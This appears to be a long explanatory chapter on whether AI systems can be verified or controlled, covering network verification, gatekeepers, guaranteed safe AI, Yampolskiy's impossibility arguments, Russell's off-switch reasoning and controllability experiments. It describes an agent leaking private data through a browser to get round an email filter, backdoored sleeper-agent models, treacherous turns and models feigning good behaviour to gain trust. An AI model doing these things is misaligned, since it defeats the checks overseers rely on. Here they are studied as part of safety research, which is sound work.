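The competition includes no claim that a network is harmless to humans. A verifier requires the unsafe outputs to be defined as a set of numbers, but whether a message or a payment does harm depends on people and events outside the network. Engineers therefore prove a different property, which they hope is close enough to harmlessness.

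The test with chatbot messages shows how wide the gap can be. It uses two small networks, one for messages that ask a chatbot whether it is human and one for medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all of their number lists, and used α,β-CROWN to check whether the network gave every point in the box the same verdict. It found an exception in 662 of 1,080 boxes, though the exception may not correspond to any actual sentence. A rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also does not cover the language model, which does most of the interpreting.

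Claims about the physical world can be proved where engineers have equations for it. Another test combines a network with the physics of simple machines, each described by two to six numbers such as position and speed. The question is whether a machine that starts in a safe region will stay there forever. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve cases, proving six and refuting six. It also settled all 80 questions in a related test on a drone. But that test represents the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. If a gust of wind pushes the drone in a way that the approximation misses, the proof doesn't cover it.

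No one has equations that predict what a clerk will do with a wrong figure or how a lonely person will respond to a persuasive message. A safety formula that forbids all output would make the network useless, so a usable one has to allow some outputs, and the proof will be only as good as the choice of which ones to allow.

### Testing "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further and argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour. Yao reasons that they would need such a list to produce a complete set of training examples, so the project contradicts itself. But people can often recognise a harmful act without having a complete rule for harm. By the same reasoning, no network could learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for what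 a cat looks like. The argument is a fair warning against expecting perfection from examples, but it is not evidence that networks must be dangerous.

Yao adds five mathematical arguments. One is that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training will practically never find one. The small network at the start of this section is a counterexample. If an engineer changes every one of its seven weights and offsets by up to 0.1 in either direction, y still cannot exceed 1.42. The networks that satisfy y ≤ 1.5 therefore include a seven-dimensional block with nonzero volume. The volume is zero only for requirements with no margin, such as that an output must equal exactly 0.3.

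Yao's own experiment fits a small but nonzero volume of safe policies better than it fits the theorem's zero volume. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, and random sampling would almost surely never hit a set of zero volume. Safe policies were rare in that sample, but training does not choose weights at random, so the result doesn't show how often training produces a safe policy.

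The argument about verification is much stronger. Yao proves that checking a policy for perfect safety is coNP-complete, in line with the earlier results on networks. Yao answers the objection that worst cases are rare by saying that a capable AI would search for the rare inputs on which it can do damage. That is a good reason to want a proof instead of a measure of average safety, but not a reason to think the proof will be hard to find, because a proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones. The difficulty in the theorem comes from the choice of network, and someone has to build that network out of a hard puzzle. Yao also describes a policy with a hidden trap that only a secret key sets off, but a developer who insists on a proof would reject that policy.

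Yao then claims that allowing a few errors doesn't help. The theorem for this case holds only if the tolerance is below the system's smallest possible nonzero error rate. With 100 bits of input, all equally likely, that rate is about 8 × 10^−31. Yao nevertheless counts a tolerance of one in a billion as hard to verify for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because more complex inputs push the limit further below one in a billion. Testers can check tolerances above the limit by sampling. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. The weakness of such testing is that the tests may not resemble real use, especially if the system can tell the two apart.

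The remaining arguments have less support. Yao points out that a system needs millions of real examples to encounter a one-in-a-million disaster. Airlines have the same problem, and they train pilots for engine failures in simulators. Yao also asserts that the world's safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, but doesn't measure either quantity. Only experiments can settle the claim that training for capability generally works against safety, because it is about how networks behave in practice.

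Yao leaves developers three options: limit what AI systems can do, accept some risk, or find designs that are safe by construction.

### Checking actions instead of predicting them

One such design checks each action when the system attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict what the system will do. Suppose HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T and then harms people, needs approval from a separate gatekeeper program before each action. If T finishes, the gatekeeper blocks the harmful action, and if T never finishes, HaltHarm never attempts one. The gatekeeper therefore prevents the harm without stopping any harmless run. This does not contradict the containment theorem, which is about deciding whether a program is harmful before it runs.

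*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents. One boundary encloses everything an agent can do, and the other encloses everything its safeguards cover. In one example, an agent has tools for email, a database and web browsing, and its developers have installed a filter on outgoing email. The agent looks up private data, writes it into a web address and opens that address with the browser, so the data leaves by a route that no safeguard covers.

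McCann's remedy is to let the agent's programs run any computation but give them no means of acting. They can only submit requests in a fixed format, which state the action, the requester and the details. A gatekeeper checks each request and either carries it out or refuses it. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the gatekeeper examines the request and not the behaviour of the program that submitted it. McCann, who works at Mashin, reports a companion proof of 454 theorems in Rocq, the proof checker formerly named Coq. He concedes that the separation is old. Operating systems already require programs to request access before they open a file.

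The guarantee is that nothing happens without a check, but McCann says it doesn't cover whether the rules are right. In the browser example, the request to open a web address would now reach the gatekeeper, but a rule that allows all addresses would still let the data out. A rule that allows only three known addresses would stop the leak, but it would also prevent most research on the web.

A gatekeeper can also stop only the harm it can detect from the current request and earlier ones. If the payroll agent may pay up to 5,000 at a time, it could make a hundred payments to the same stranger. A gatekeeper that keeps a running total would catch this. A request to deliver a program is much harder to check, because judging what the program will do brings back the original problem. And a gatekeeper can't make the agent do its work, so it can't protect staff who go unpaid because the agent submitted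 no requests.

Developers can also restrict what the agent can express. Instead of writing a payroll program, it might fill in a form with an employee's number and an amount. The developers can then prove things about every form it could submit. McCann accepts that such restrictions can make an agent's behaviour decidable, but notes that there may still be far too many possibilities to check. An agent that makes twenty tool calls, choosing each time among ten tools with a hundred settings each, has 10^60 possible courses of action. Developers don't need to consider all of these to prove something about each form separately, but they may need to if the proof concerns the combined effect of twenty forms.

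### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a more ambitious plan called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this plan under the name Safeguarded AI.

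The kind of gatekeeper McCann describes checks a request against a rule, but this plan would also cover what happens after the action. For a delivery drone, the world model would contain the physics of flight, and the specification might forbid the drone from leaving a flight corridor.

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can write the world model. The proof fails if the model omits something that matters, and attackers are the most likely to exploit an omission because they look for one. Supporters can answer that the model need not be exact. It could specify only that the wind may blow from any direction at up to 15 metres per second, and a proof would then cover every such wind. This is a good answer for drones. But fewer useful actions can be proved safe with a vaguer model, and for an assistant that talks to millions of people, almost none might be provable with a model vague enough to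 be true.

The parts of the plan already work together on a small scale, as in the competition's machines with two to six numbers, but no developer has produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose agent. The plan looks most promising where physics or accounting rules describe the consequences well and a failure is serious enough to justify the work.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, experts wrote the proofs by hand, and the work this took was a major obstacle. AI has greatly reduced that work. On 7 October 2026, Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts the day before that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics, some of them with Lean proofs. He added that AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

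Because a proof checker tests every step, people can accept a proof from a system they don't trust. Gumbau Mezquita worries that a system allowed to adopt only provably safe changes would have to forgo useful ones, but it would forgo fewer if proofs were easier to produce.

AI also helps to build the verifiers. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, is "vibe-coded", meaning that a person described what the software should do and AI wrote the code. It settled 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers, though a clean record in a competition doesn't prove that the tool is sound. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), which studied whether language models can write provably sound parts for such tools, warns that the models' code often contains errors that make it unfit even for a soundness check.

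α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 claims about traffic-sign readers and proved none. A better prover could not have proved those 36, because they are false. Some true claims may also be impossible to prove in practice. Most computer scientists believe that coNP-complete problems have no quickly checkable proofs in general. If they are right, then for some safe networks even the shortest proof of safety is too long for any AI to write out.

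People must also still read the statement the AI has proved. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean statement was correct but gave a weaker bound than the paper. The weaker bound also refutes the hypothesis, so the difference was harmless, but a small difference in a safety claim could matter a great deal.

An alternative to proving things about models is to use them to write software that can itself be proved to have certain properties. A company could ask a model for a payroll program together with a machine-checked proof that every payment goes to someone on the staff list. The program would then have that property regardless of the model's goals. But the proof would not rule out the program adding names to the list, so someone would need to check for that.

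## Why do some researchers think no method of control can work?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no proof, barrier or training method can keep people safely in control of a superintelligence. His 2020 paper, *On Controllability of AI*, gathers arguments for this from thirteen fields, including control theory, economics and moral philosophy. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, makes the same case.

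The 2020 paper deals with what Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the systems in between, which include today's language models, to future work.

### Four ways to stop a car

Uuk and colleagues took their four kinds of control from Yampolskiy, who illustrates them with a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, which Uuk and colleagues call intention-based, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being asked, because it predicts that a workout would benefit the passenger.

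He argues that no form of control can fully protect people while also respecting their choices. In his view, explicit control is dangerous, delegated control leaves people with no say, and the two forms in between give up some safety and some of people's say.

An AI system can't be both safe and obedient when someone insists on a harmful order. If a passenger in a self-driving car demands a stop in fast traffic, the car must either risk a crash or refuse. But most orders don't create this conflict, and one car can combine several kinds of control. It could pull over safely by default and have an emergency handle that stops it immediately, as trains do. Yampolskiy draws a graph in which control falls as capability rises, but the curves illustrate his view and aren't based on measurements.

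Yampolskiy's main example of delegated control is a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligence would carry out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy objects that this puts an imagined future humanity in charge of the present one. His objection is strong if nobody can reverse the handover, but weaker if people can, just as a patient who follows a doctor's advice is still free to leave.

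Some people who expect control to fail hope for alignment instead. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compared people controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. He thinks people would probably need an aligned superintelligence to survive. Yampolskiy compares people to babies, who are much safer with their far more intelligent parents than without them but are not in charge.

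### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control can never be complete uses a single order, "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it hasn't followed the order. He models this on the sentence "This sentence is false".

The argument shows that no system can follow every order that can be put into words. That applies to a dog or a toy robot as much as to a superintelligence, and nobody concludes that toy robots are uncontrollable. "Disobey!" is a poor test of control because, on its own, it doesn't specify what the speaker wants. But it has an ordinary meaning when an earlier order is in force. For example, a passenger who says "Stop" and then "Disobey that" wants the car to keep going.

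Nor does the paradox affect other orders. Developers could have the AI reply that the order contradicts itself and then obey the next one.

Conflicts between people are a bigger problem. Yampolskiy argues that an AI that obeys malicious users endangers everyone, but if they can't control it, the rest of us can't either. Banks avoid this dilemma with ordinary computers by letting customers move only their own money. Similar restrictions could work for an AI, but people would first have to agree on who may give a superintelligence which orders.

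### Unpredictable, unexplainable, unverifiable

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that people cannot predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions, and would then be as intelligent as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

A similar argument works for chess. Someone who could predict every move of the best chess program could play as well as it does. But a beginner can predict that the program will make only legal moves and will win. Engineers often need only to predict that a system will stay within certain rules, such as that an agent will never send a payment above a fixed limit. Predicting that a system will achieve its goal is less reassuring, because the goal may be wrong, which would make the system dangerous. The proof also assumes that people predict unaided, but developers can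 sometimes find out what a program will do by running a copy on the same input, even if they are less intelligent than the program.

Yampolskiy uses "unexplainable" to mean that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and understandable to people. Cheng (2026) argues for something similar in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If readable rules could capture everything a language model can do, they would amount to an expert system, an older kind of program that follows rules people wrote by hand. Expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists. But this evidence covers only the expert systems that people have built. A far longer set of rules might match a language model, though nobody could read it in a lifetime.

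People can often do without a full explanation because they can check the answer. If an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, it needn't explain how it found the factors. Advice on running an economy is much harder to check, and a warning from Yampolskiy applies to such cases. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his book, he says that people who get used to accepting answers without explanations won't notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative.

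His third claim is that nobody can verify an AI with complete certainty, since the proof, the software that checks it and the hardware may all contain errors. This is correct, but the same doubt applies to every long calculation. This doubt matters to his argument because he holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human extinction is possible.

He adds that every security system eventually fails, but that doesn't follow from the fact that every system *can* fail. A barrier with a 1% chance of failing each year will almost certainly fail in the long run. But if engineers halve the risk every year, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%, so the barrier has at least a 98% chance of never failing. Defenders may not be able to improve that fast against an opponent that is also improving.

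### Must the controller be as clever as the machine?

Yampolskiy draws on the law of requisite variety, a principle of control theory that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to cope with the disturbances it faces. If ten disturbances can occur and the regulator has only two responses, at least five different outcomes remain possible. Yampolskiy infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one.

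But the law assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. Cutting the power breaks this assumption, because the machine ends up off whichever way it was misbehaving. An off switch gives people much less than full control, and it works only as long as the machine can't stop them from using it.

Yampolskiy also argues that anything able to control a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, and would itself need a controller, and so on without end. But some tasks are easier to check than to do. For example, a small proof checker can reject a faulty proof from an AI that is far better at mathematics than the checker's programmers. Few of the things people want from an AI are as precise as a theorem, though.

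### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy complains that researchers are trying to solve the control problem without first showing that it has a solution. He found no proof of this in the literature and puts the burden of proof on those who say control is possible. The publisher's announcement adds that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Merion West's interview with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, the interviewer takes the opposite view, that people who want to restrict software must first show how it could end humanity.

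The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't make control impossible. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design that anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. The claim that control is impossible therefore needs a proof too. Yampolskiy says that impossibility theorems from other fields strongly support it, but many of them show only that several ideal requirements can't all hold at once. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this about voting, for example, but elections can still be useful without meeting all of his requirements.

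Deciding whether to build something is different from deciding whether a theorem is true. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy regulators before it carries passengers, because it chose to build the plane and other people will bear the risk. Regulators require evidence that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, typically expected less than once in a billion flight hours, rather than proof that it can't happen. It seems right to ask the same of AI developers, and to be stricter with a system whose first failure could leave no chance to recover. But banning everything that lacks a proof of safety would rule out almost all software.

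Yampolskiy's recommendations are milder than his conclusion. He wants more safety research, ways to undo decisions, and possibly moratoriums or partial bans. He also suggests building many narrow systems instead of one powerful general one, and writes that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts".

### Rules that fit the same tests

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a related argument about existing language models in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American. He calls alignment "a fool's errand" because tests cover only a tiny part of the situations a model might encounter.

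Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to always tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. The results of every test before that date would fit both rules equally well. The second rule could use any later date, so there are infinitely many such rules, and Arvan concludes that researchers can't find out which one a model has learned until it is too late.

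The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about emeralds in the 1950s. All the emeralds people have examined are green, but they are also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, every bridge standing today fits the rule "stands until next Tuesday". If the argument ruled out trusting AI, it would also rule out trusting bridges.

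It would also undermine Arvan's own remedy. He thinks people can make AI behave acceptably only through the policing, deterrence and social incentives they use with one another. But even if a system has always responded to penalties, its behavior is also consistent with a rule under which it stops responding at some later date.

Since test results can't distinguish between the two rules, people have to rely on how plausible each rule was before testing. The odd rule is absurd for emeralds and bridges but less so for AI, because a model with a hidden aim might have a reason to behave well until it gains power, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Networks can learn such rules. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training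 didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

Still, a model gets the date only from its input, so testers can tell it that the year is 2026 or 2040. And if two networks of the same design would respond differently to some future input, their weights already differ, so researchers might find the difference by examining the weights. Arvan doesn't think this can work, but his argument about limited tests doesn't show that it can't. His argument about power is stronger, because no model has ever been tested while holding power over humanity, and a capable model might recognize a simulation.

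### Irreducible behaviour and rival systems

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to argue that no number of layers of supervision can guarantee alignment. A system limited to Presburger arithmetic, which deals with adding whole numbers but not multiplying them, is predictable, but they consider it too weak for general intelligence. A system expressive enough for general intelligence will meet true statements that it can't prove. It then has to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable results. Any system supervising it has the same limitation.

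They also prove that no algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether its answers will eventually stop changing. The proof resembles the one with HaltHarm. The agent runs an arbitrary program, and its answers become constant only if that program stops. They infer from this that steering an AI is "equally impossible".

That inference is mistaken, because people can control many things they can't predict. A casino can't predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but it sets the payouts to make money. Similarly, a gatekeeper can block an agent's emails without anyone knowing what the agent will write. The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), words its claim more narrowly. It rules out "full orchestrated controllability" and allows for "soft controllability".

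Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as inevitable and propose to manage it with many competing AI systems. The systems would have different or only partly overlapping goals, so that no single one dominates. They argue that the chance of all the systems becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If five independent systems each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

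But the systems may not be independent. The researchers themselves suggest that similarities between models may come from shared training data. If there is a 2% chance that a common flaw makes all five harmful, the joint risk is at least 2%, which is two thousand times the 0.001% risk for independent systems. One harmful system may also be enough to cause a disaster. If each system independently has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, with five systems and 88% with twenty. Adding systems makes the world safer only if the others can stop a harmful one in time.

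The experiments don't test this. In one set, commercial models including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok debated questions such as how to stop the exploitation of nature, while a human tried to provoke them. In another, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, argued for extreme positions against other open models. The researchers tracked the meaning, tone and complexity of each comment. The commercial models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning, and the open models' comments formed more than twelve. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports that commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but that this rigidity also made them harder to correct if they were already off course.

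The different provocateurs may explain some of the difference. More importantly, the models only talked, and no agent had to stop another from doing something harmful.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues are much less pessimistic than Yampolskiy. They think AI is unlikely to develop an ambition to harm people, because it has no evolved drives, and they consider human misuse the most plausible danger.

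### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, takes the danger seriously but thinks a better design could avoid it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he writes that "we would be toast" if people were handed a finished superintelligent machine and asked to work out how to control it. But people get to design the machine, and Russell proposes machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because they may know something about their preferences that it doesn't.

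Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 30% chance of costing them 10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the machine lets a person decide, and the person always judges correctly, only good plans go ahead and the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the average is

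0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 when e is below 30%. So the machine should defer if the chance that the person is wrong about the plan is lower than the chance that the plan is bad.

A machine that is 99% sure of its plan has a reason to defer only to people who are wrong less than 1% of the time. Russell says that the machine "will never achieve complete certainty" about human preferences, but it has little reason to defer if little uncertainty remains. He also admits that people are inconsistent and want conflicting things, and asks what a robot should learn from someone who enjoys the suffering of others.

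Yampolskiy objects that a machine that doesn't know how to do its job can't be safely controlled. This seems wrong, since an employee who asks when in doubt is easier to direct than one who never asks. His better objection is that developers may not use Russell's design. He notes that about 10,000 people attend the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, but perhaps 100 go to a safety workshop there. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build it, but a safe design helps only if developers adopt it. So far they have mostly trained language models to imitate text and earn approval or other rewards, which is not what Russell proposed.

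### Safety rules in the planner

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that language models are uncontrollable but that AI in general is not. In talks since 2023, he has argued that every token a language model produces has some chance e of taking the answer off course, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but models can often correct a mistake a few lines later.

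LeCun's alternative is "objective-driven" AI. One part of the system, the world model, predicts the consequences of each possible action. Another part scores those consequences, and a planner picks the action with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

A kitchen robot chopping vegetables next to a child might give fast, wide strokes a task penalty of 2 and a guardrail penalty of 1,000, and slow, careful strokes a task penalty of 5 and a guardrail penalty of 0. It would then choose the slow strokes. A language model might have learned from examples to be careful, but the robot's planner applies the guardrail every time it chooses an action.

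The design is promising because engineers can see the rule and change it. But it fails if the world model doesn't detect the child, or if nobody thought to penalize some other harm. A powerful planner makes such gaps more dangerous because it searches for actions with low penalties, and an overlooked harm adds no penalty. LeCun expects engineers to find and fix these problems gradually, as they did with jet engines. That is reasonable as long as people can survive the early failures.

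### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that control depends on who is more intelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They also distinguish capability from power, since a system that is very good at planning may still have no access to a company's bank account.

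Researchers who think AI can be controlled expect companies to give it important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They argue that a system that took instructions far too literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They expect control to come from a combination of familiar measures, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and circuit breakers that halt a system when something looks wrong.

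This is a good reply to Yampolskiy's demand for perfection, because imperfect safeguards can be more reliable in combination. If three independent safeguards each miss 5% of dangerous actions, together they miss 0.05^3, or one in 8,000. But an agent looking for a way past them may find a weakness that all three share. A good record in minor jobs is also weak evidence of safety if the system is behaving well to gain trust. And the argument assumes that companies will withhold access until a system has earned it, even when their competitors don't.

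### What AI experts believe

According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0% (LeCun) to about 50% (the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Yampolskiy). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field looked for the beliefs behind these differences.

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 experts took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five are the most relevant to control:

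| Statement | All: share who agree | Safety researchers: average | Academics: average | Industry: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
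| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers tended to form two clusters. According to Field, respondents in one cluster see AI as a "controllable tool" that people can simply turn off, while those in the other see it as an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop its own drives. People in the first cluster wanted general AI sooner and knew less about AI safety. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems more capable than people, thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well or fairly well.

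Field suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. Participants who were more familiar with instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that AIs with different final goals would share some subgoals, were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, however, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It may also partly reflect the fact that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. When Field had participants read a short text, in some cases a warning by Russell or another writer, their opinions barely changed.

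The sample is also small and partly self-selected. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered these questions. Field published the results in February 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and notes that breakthroughs can change experts' beliefs quickly.

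## How far do current models do what people ask of them?

Much of the disagreement among experts is about AI that nobody has built yet. But researchers can measure how often existing models do what people ask, and the results vary widely with the model and the request.

### What control engineers measure

Before engineers design a controller, they ask which outputs an operator can produce. The reachable set of a state contains every output an operator can produce from that state in a given time with permitted inputs. Suppose a room cools by 2 degrees in an hour with the heater off and warms by 5 with the heater fully on. From 14 degrees, the reachable set after an hour is 12 to 19 degrees, and from 18 degrees it is 16 to 23. A system is controllable on a set of outputs if an operator can reach all of them from every starting state. If the room always starts between 14 and 18 degrees, it is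 controllable on the range from 16 to 19 degrees.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) applies these definitions to conversations with AI models. The state is the conversation so far, the input is the user's next message, and the output is something measurable about the reply, such as its length. A single bizarre opening could make every output unreachable, so the paper relaxes the definition of the controllable set to include any output that users can reach from a large enough share of openings, which was 90% in the experiments.

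Nobody can calculate this set from the weights of a large network, so GenCtrl estimates it by sampling. Researchers divide the possible outputs into N bins, send m randomly chosen messages after the same opening and record which bins the replies fall into. If a random message has at least a probability p of hitting a certain bin, the chance that all m messages miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep that below δ, researchers need

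m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With ten bins and both δ and p set to 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95), or 103.3, so 104 messages are enough. The formula requires no knowledge of the network, so it works equally well for small and huge models.

To estimate the controllable set, researchers repeat this for k random openings and keep only the outputs that they reached from all of them. The number of openings they need is

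k ≥ log(ε × δ′) / log(1 − α)

Here α is the share of openings that may fail, ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and δ′ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With α at 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, k, the number of openings, is 57. The chances of error add up over the 57 openings, so δ must be stricter for each one. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises m, the number of conversations per opening, only from 104 to 194. The estimate then takes 57 × 194 = 11,058 conversations, with about 92% overall confidence.

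Sampling is much less useful for finding rare failures. If we sort replies into only two bins, "safe" and "unsafe", 72 messages would be enough to find any kind of reply that occurs at least 5% of the time, but finding an unsafe reply that occurs once in a million messages would take about 3.7 million.

A negative result can also exaggerate the problem. Cheng and colleagues give an example with four possible openings and replies of 2, 3, 5 or 8 words. Users can get each length from exactly three of the openings, so all four lengths are controllable if a quarter of openings may fail. But if the sample includes all four openings, the method discards every length, because users can't get it from one of them.

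Even a fully controllable model may not do what people ask. Suppose a model writes casually when asked for formal text, and vice versa. Users can get either style, so both are in the controllable set, but only users who know to ask for the opposite will get the style they want. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between what users request and what the model produces.

### Small models and narrow tasks

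In the main experiment, three small language models had to write stories with a given formality, from 0 for very casual to 1 for very formal. A separate network scored each story, and a score within 0.1 of the request counted as correct. Otherwise, the next message told the model what the user had asked for, what it had produced and whether that was too formal or too informal.

Without examples, none of the models became fully controllable in five turns, and all leaned towards formal writing. When the first message included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have about four billion parameters each, could reach every point on the scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate, with a typical error of 0.09.

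Corrections often made the models overshoot. A model whose story was too formal might write the next one far too casually, even though the message contained both numbers. Five examples with no corrections worked better than five turns of corrections with no examples for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but the opposite was true for SmolLM3-3B.

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters without examples. The range of formality that users could reach kept growing with model size, while accuracy improved quickly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model did respond to requests, but it was still off by about 0.25 on average. A model that ignored the request and always wrote at exactly 0.5 would also be off by 0.25, and one that chose its formality at random would be off by 0.33.

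Success at one task was a poor predictor of success at another. Qwen3-4B produced even or odd numbers on request without a mistake. But when Cheng and colleagues asked it for sentences with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, users could reach only 7% of the range. The model often gave stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. With Gemma3-4B, users could reach 61% of that range, but the model was not fully controllable on even and odd numbers, a much easier task for people.

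The image models had trouble counting. Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 objects, though some of that error may come from the program that counted them. The number it drew rose steadily with the number requested, so a user might be able to compensate by asking for a different number. The models were even worse at placing an object in a chosen part of the picture, and prompts could not control how vivid the colours were.

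The experiment shows that a fluent model can be bad at following a simple request, so nobody should assume control without measuring it. But it used small models and deliberately simple tasks, so it doesn't show how well people can steer a leading model of 2026. A model with a trillion parameters is about seventy times larger than the biggest Qwen model tested, and developers have trained the leading models much more heavily to follow instructions.

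The formula for such estimates works for any way of choosing messages, but each result covers only the one the researchers used. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees do not transfer to new kinds of messages, openings or measurements. It is therefore misleading for Amo Alonso and Pavone, who suggest that regulators could use such estimates, to describe them as certificates that hold independently of any particular set of prompts.

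### Control by feedback

In November 2026, Amo Alonso and Pavone proposed that engineers could govern AI models without fully understanding them. They point out that engineers never had a complete mathematical account of a jet engine, but made engines reliable by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them continuously. They argue that training alone can't make AI models reliable in this way, because no developer can list in advance every situation a model will meet, so they want a controller that acts while the model is running.

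One proposal divides a model's operation into four nested processes, each of which could have its own controller: mixing information between tokens within a layer, passing information from layer to layer, producing a reply token by token, and interacting with users or other software.

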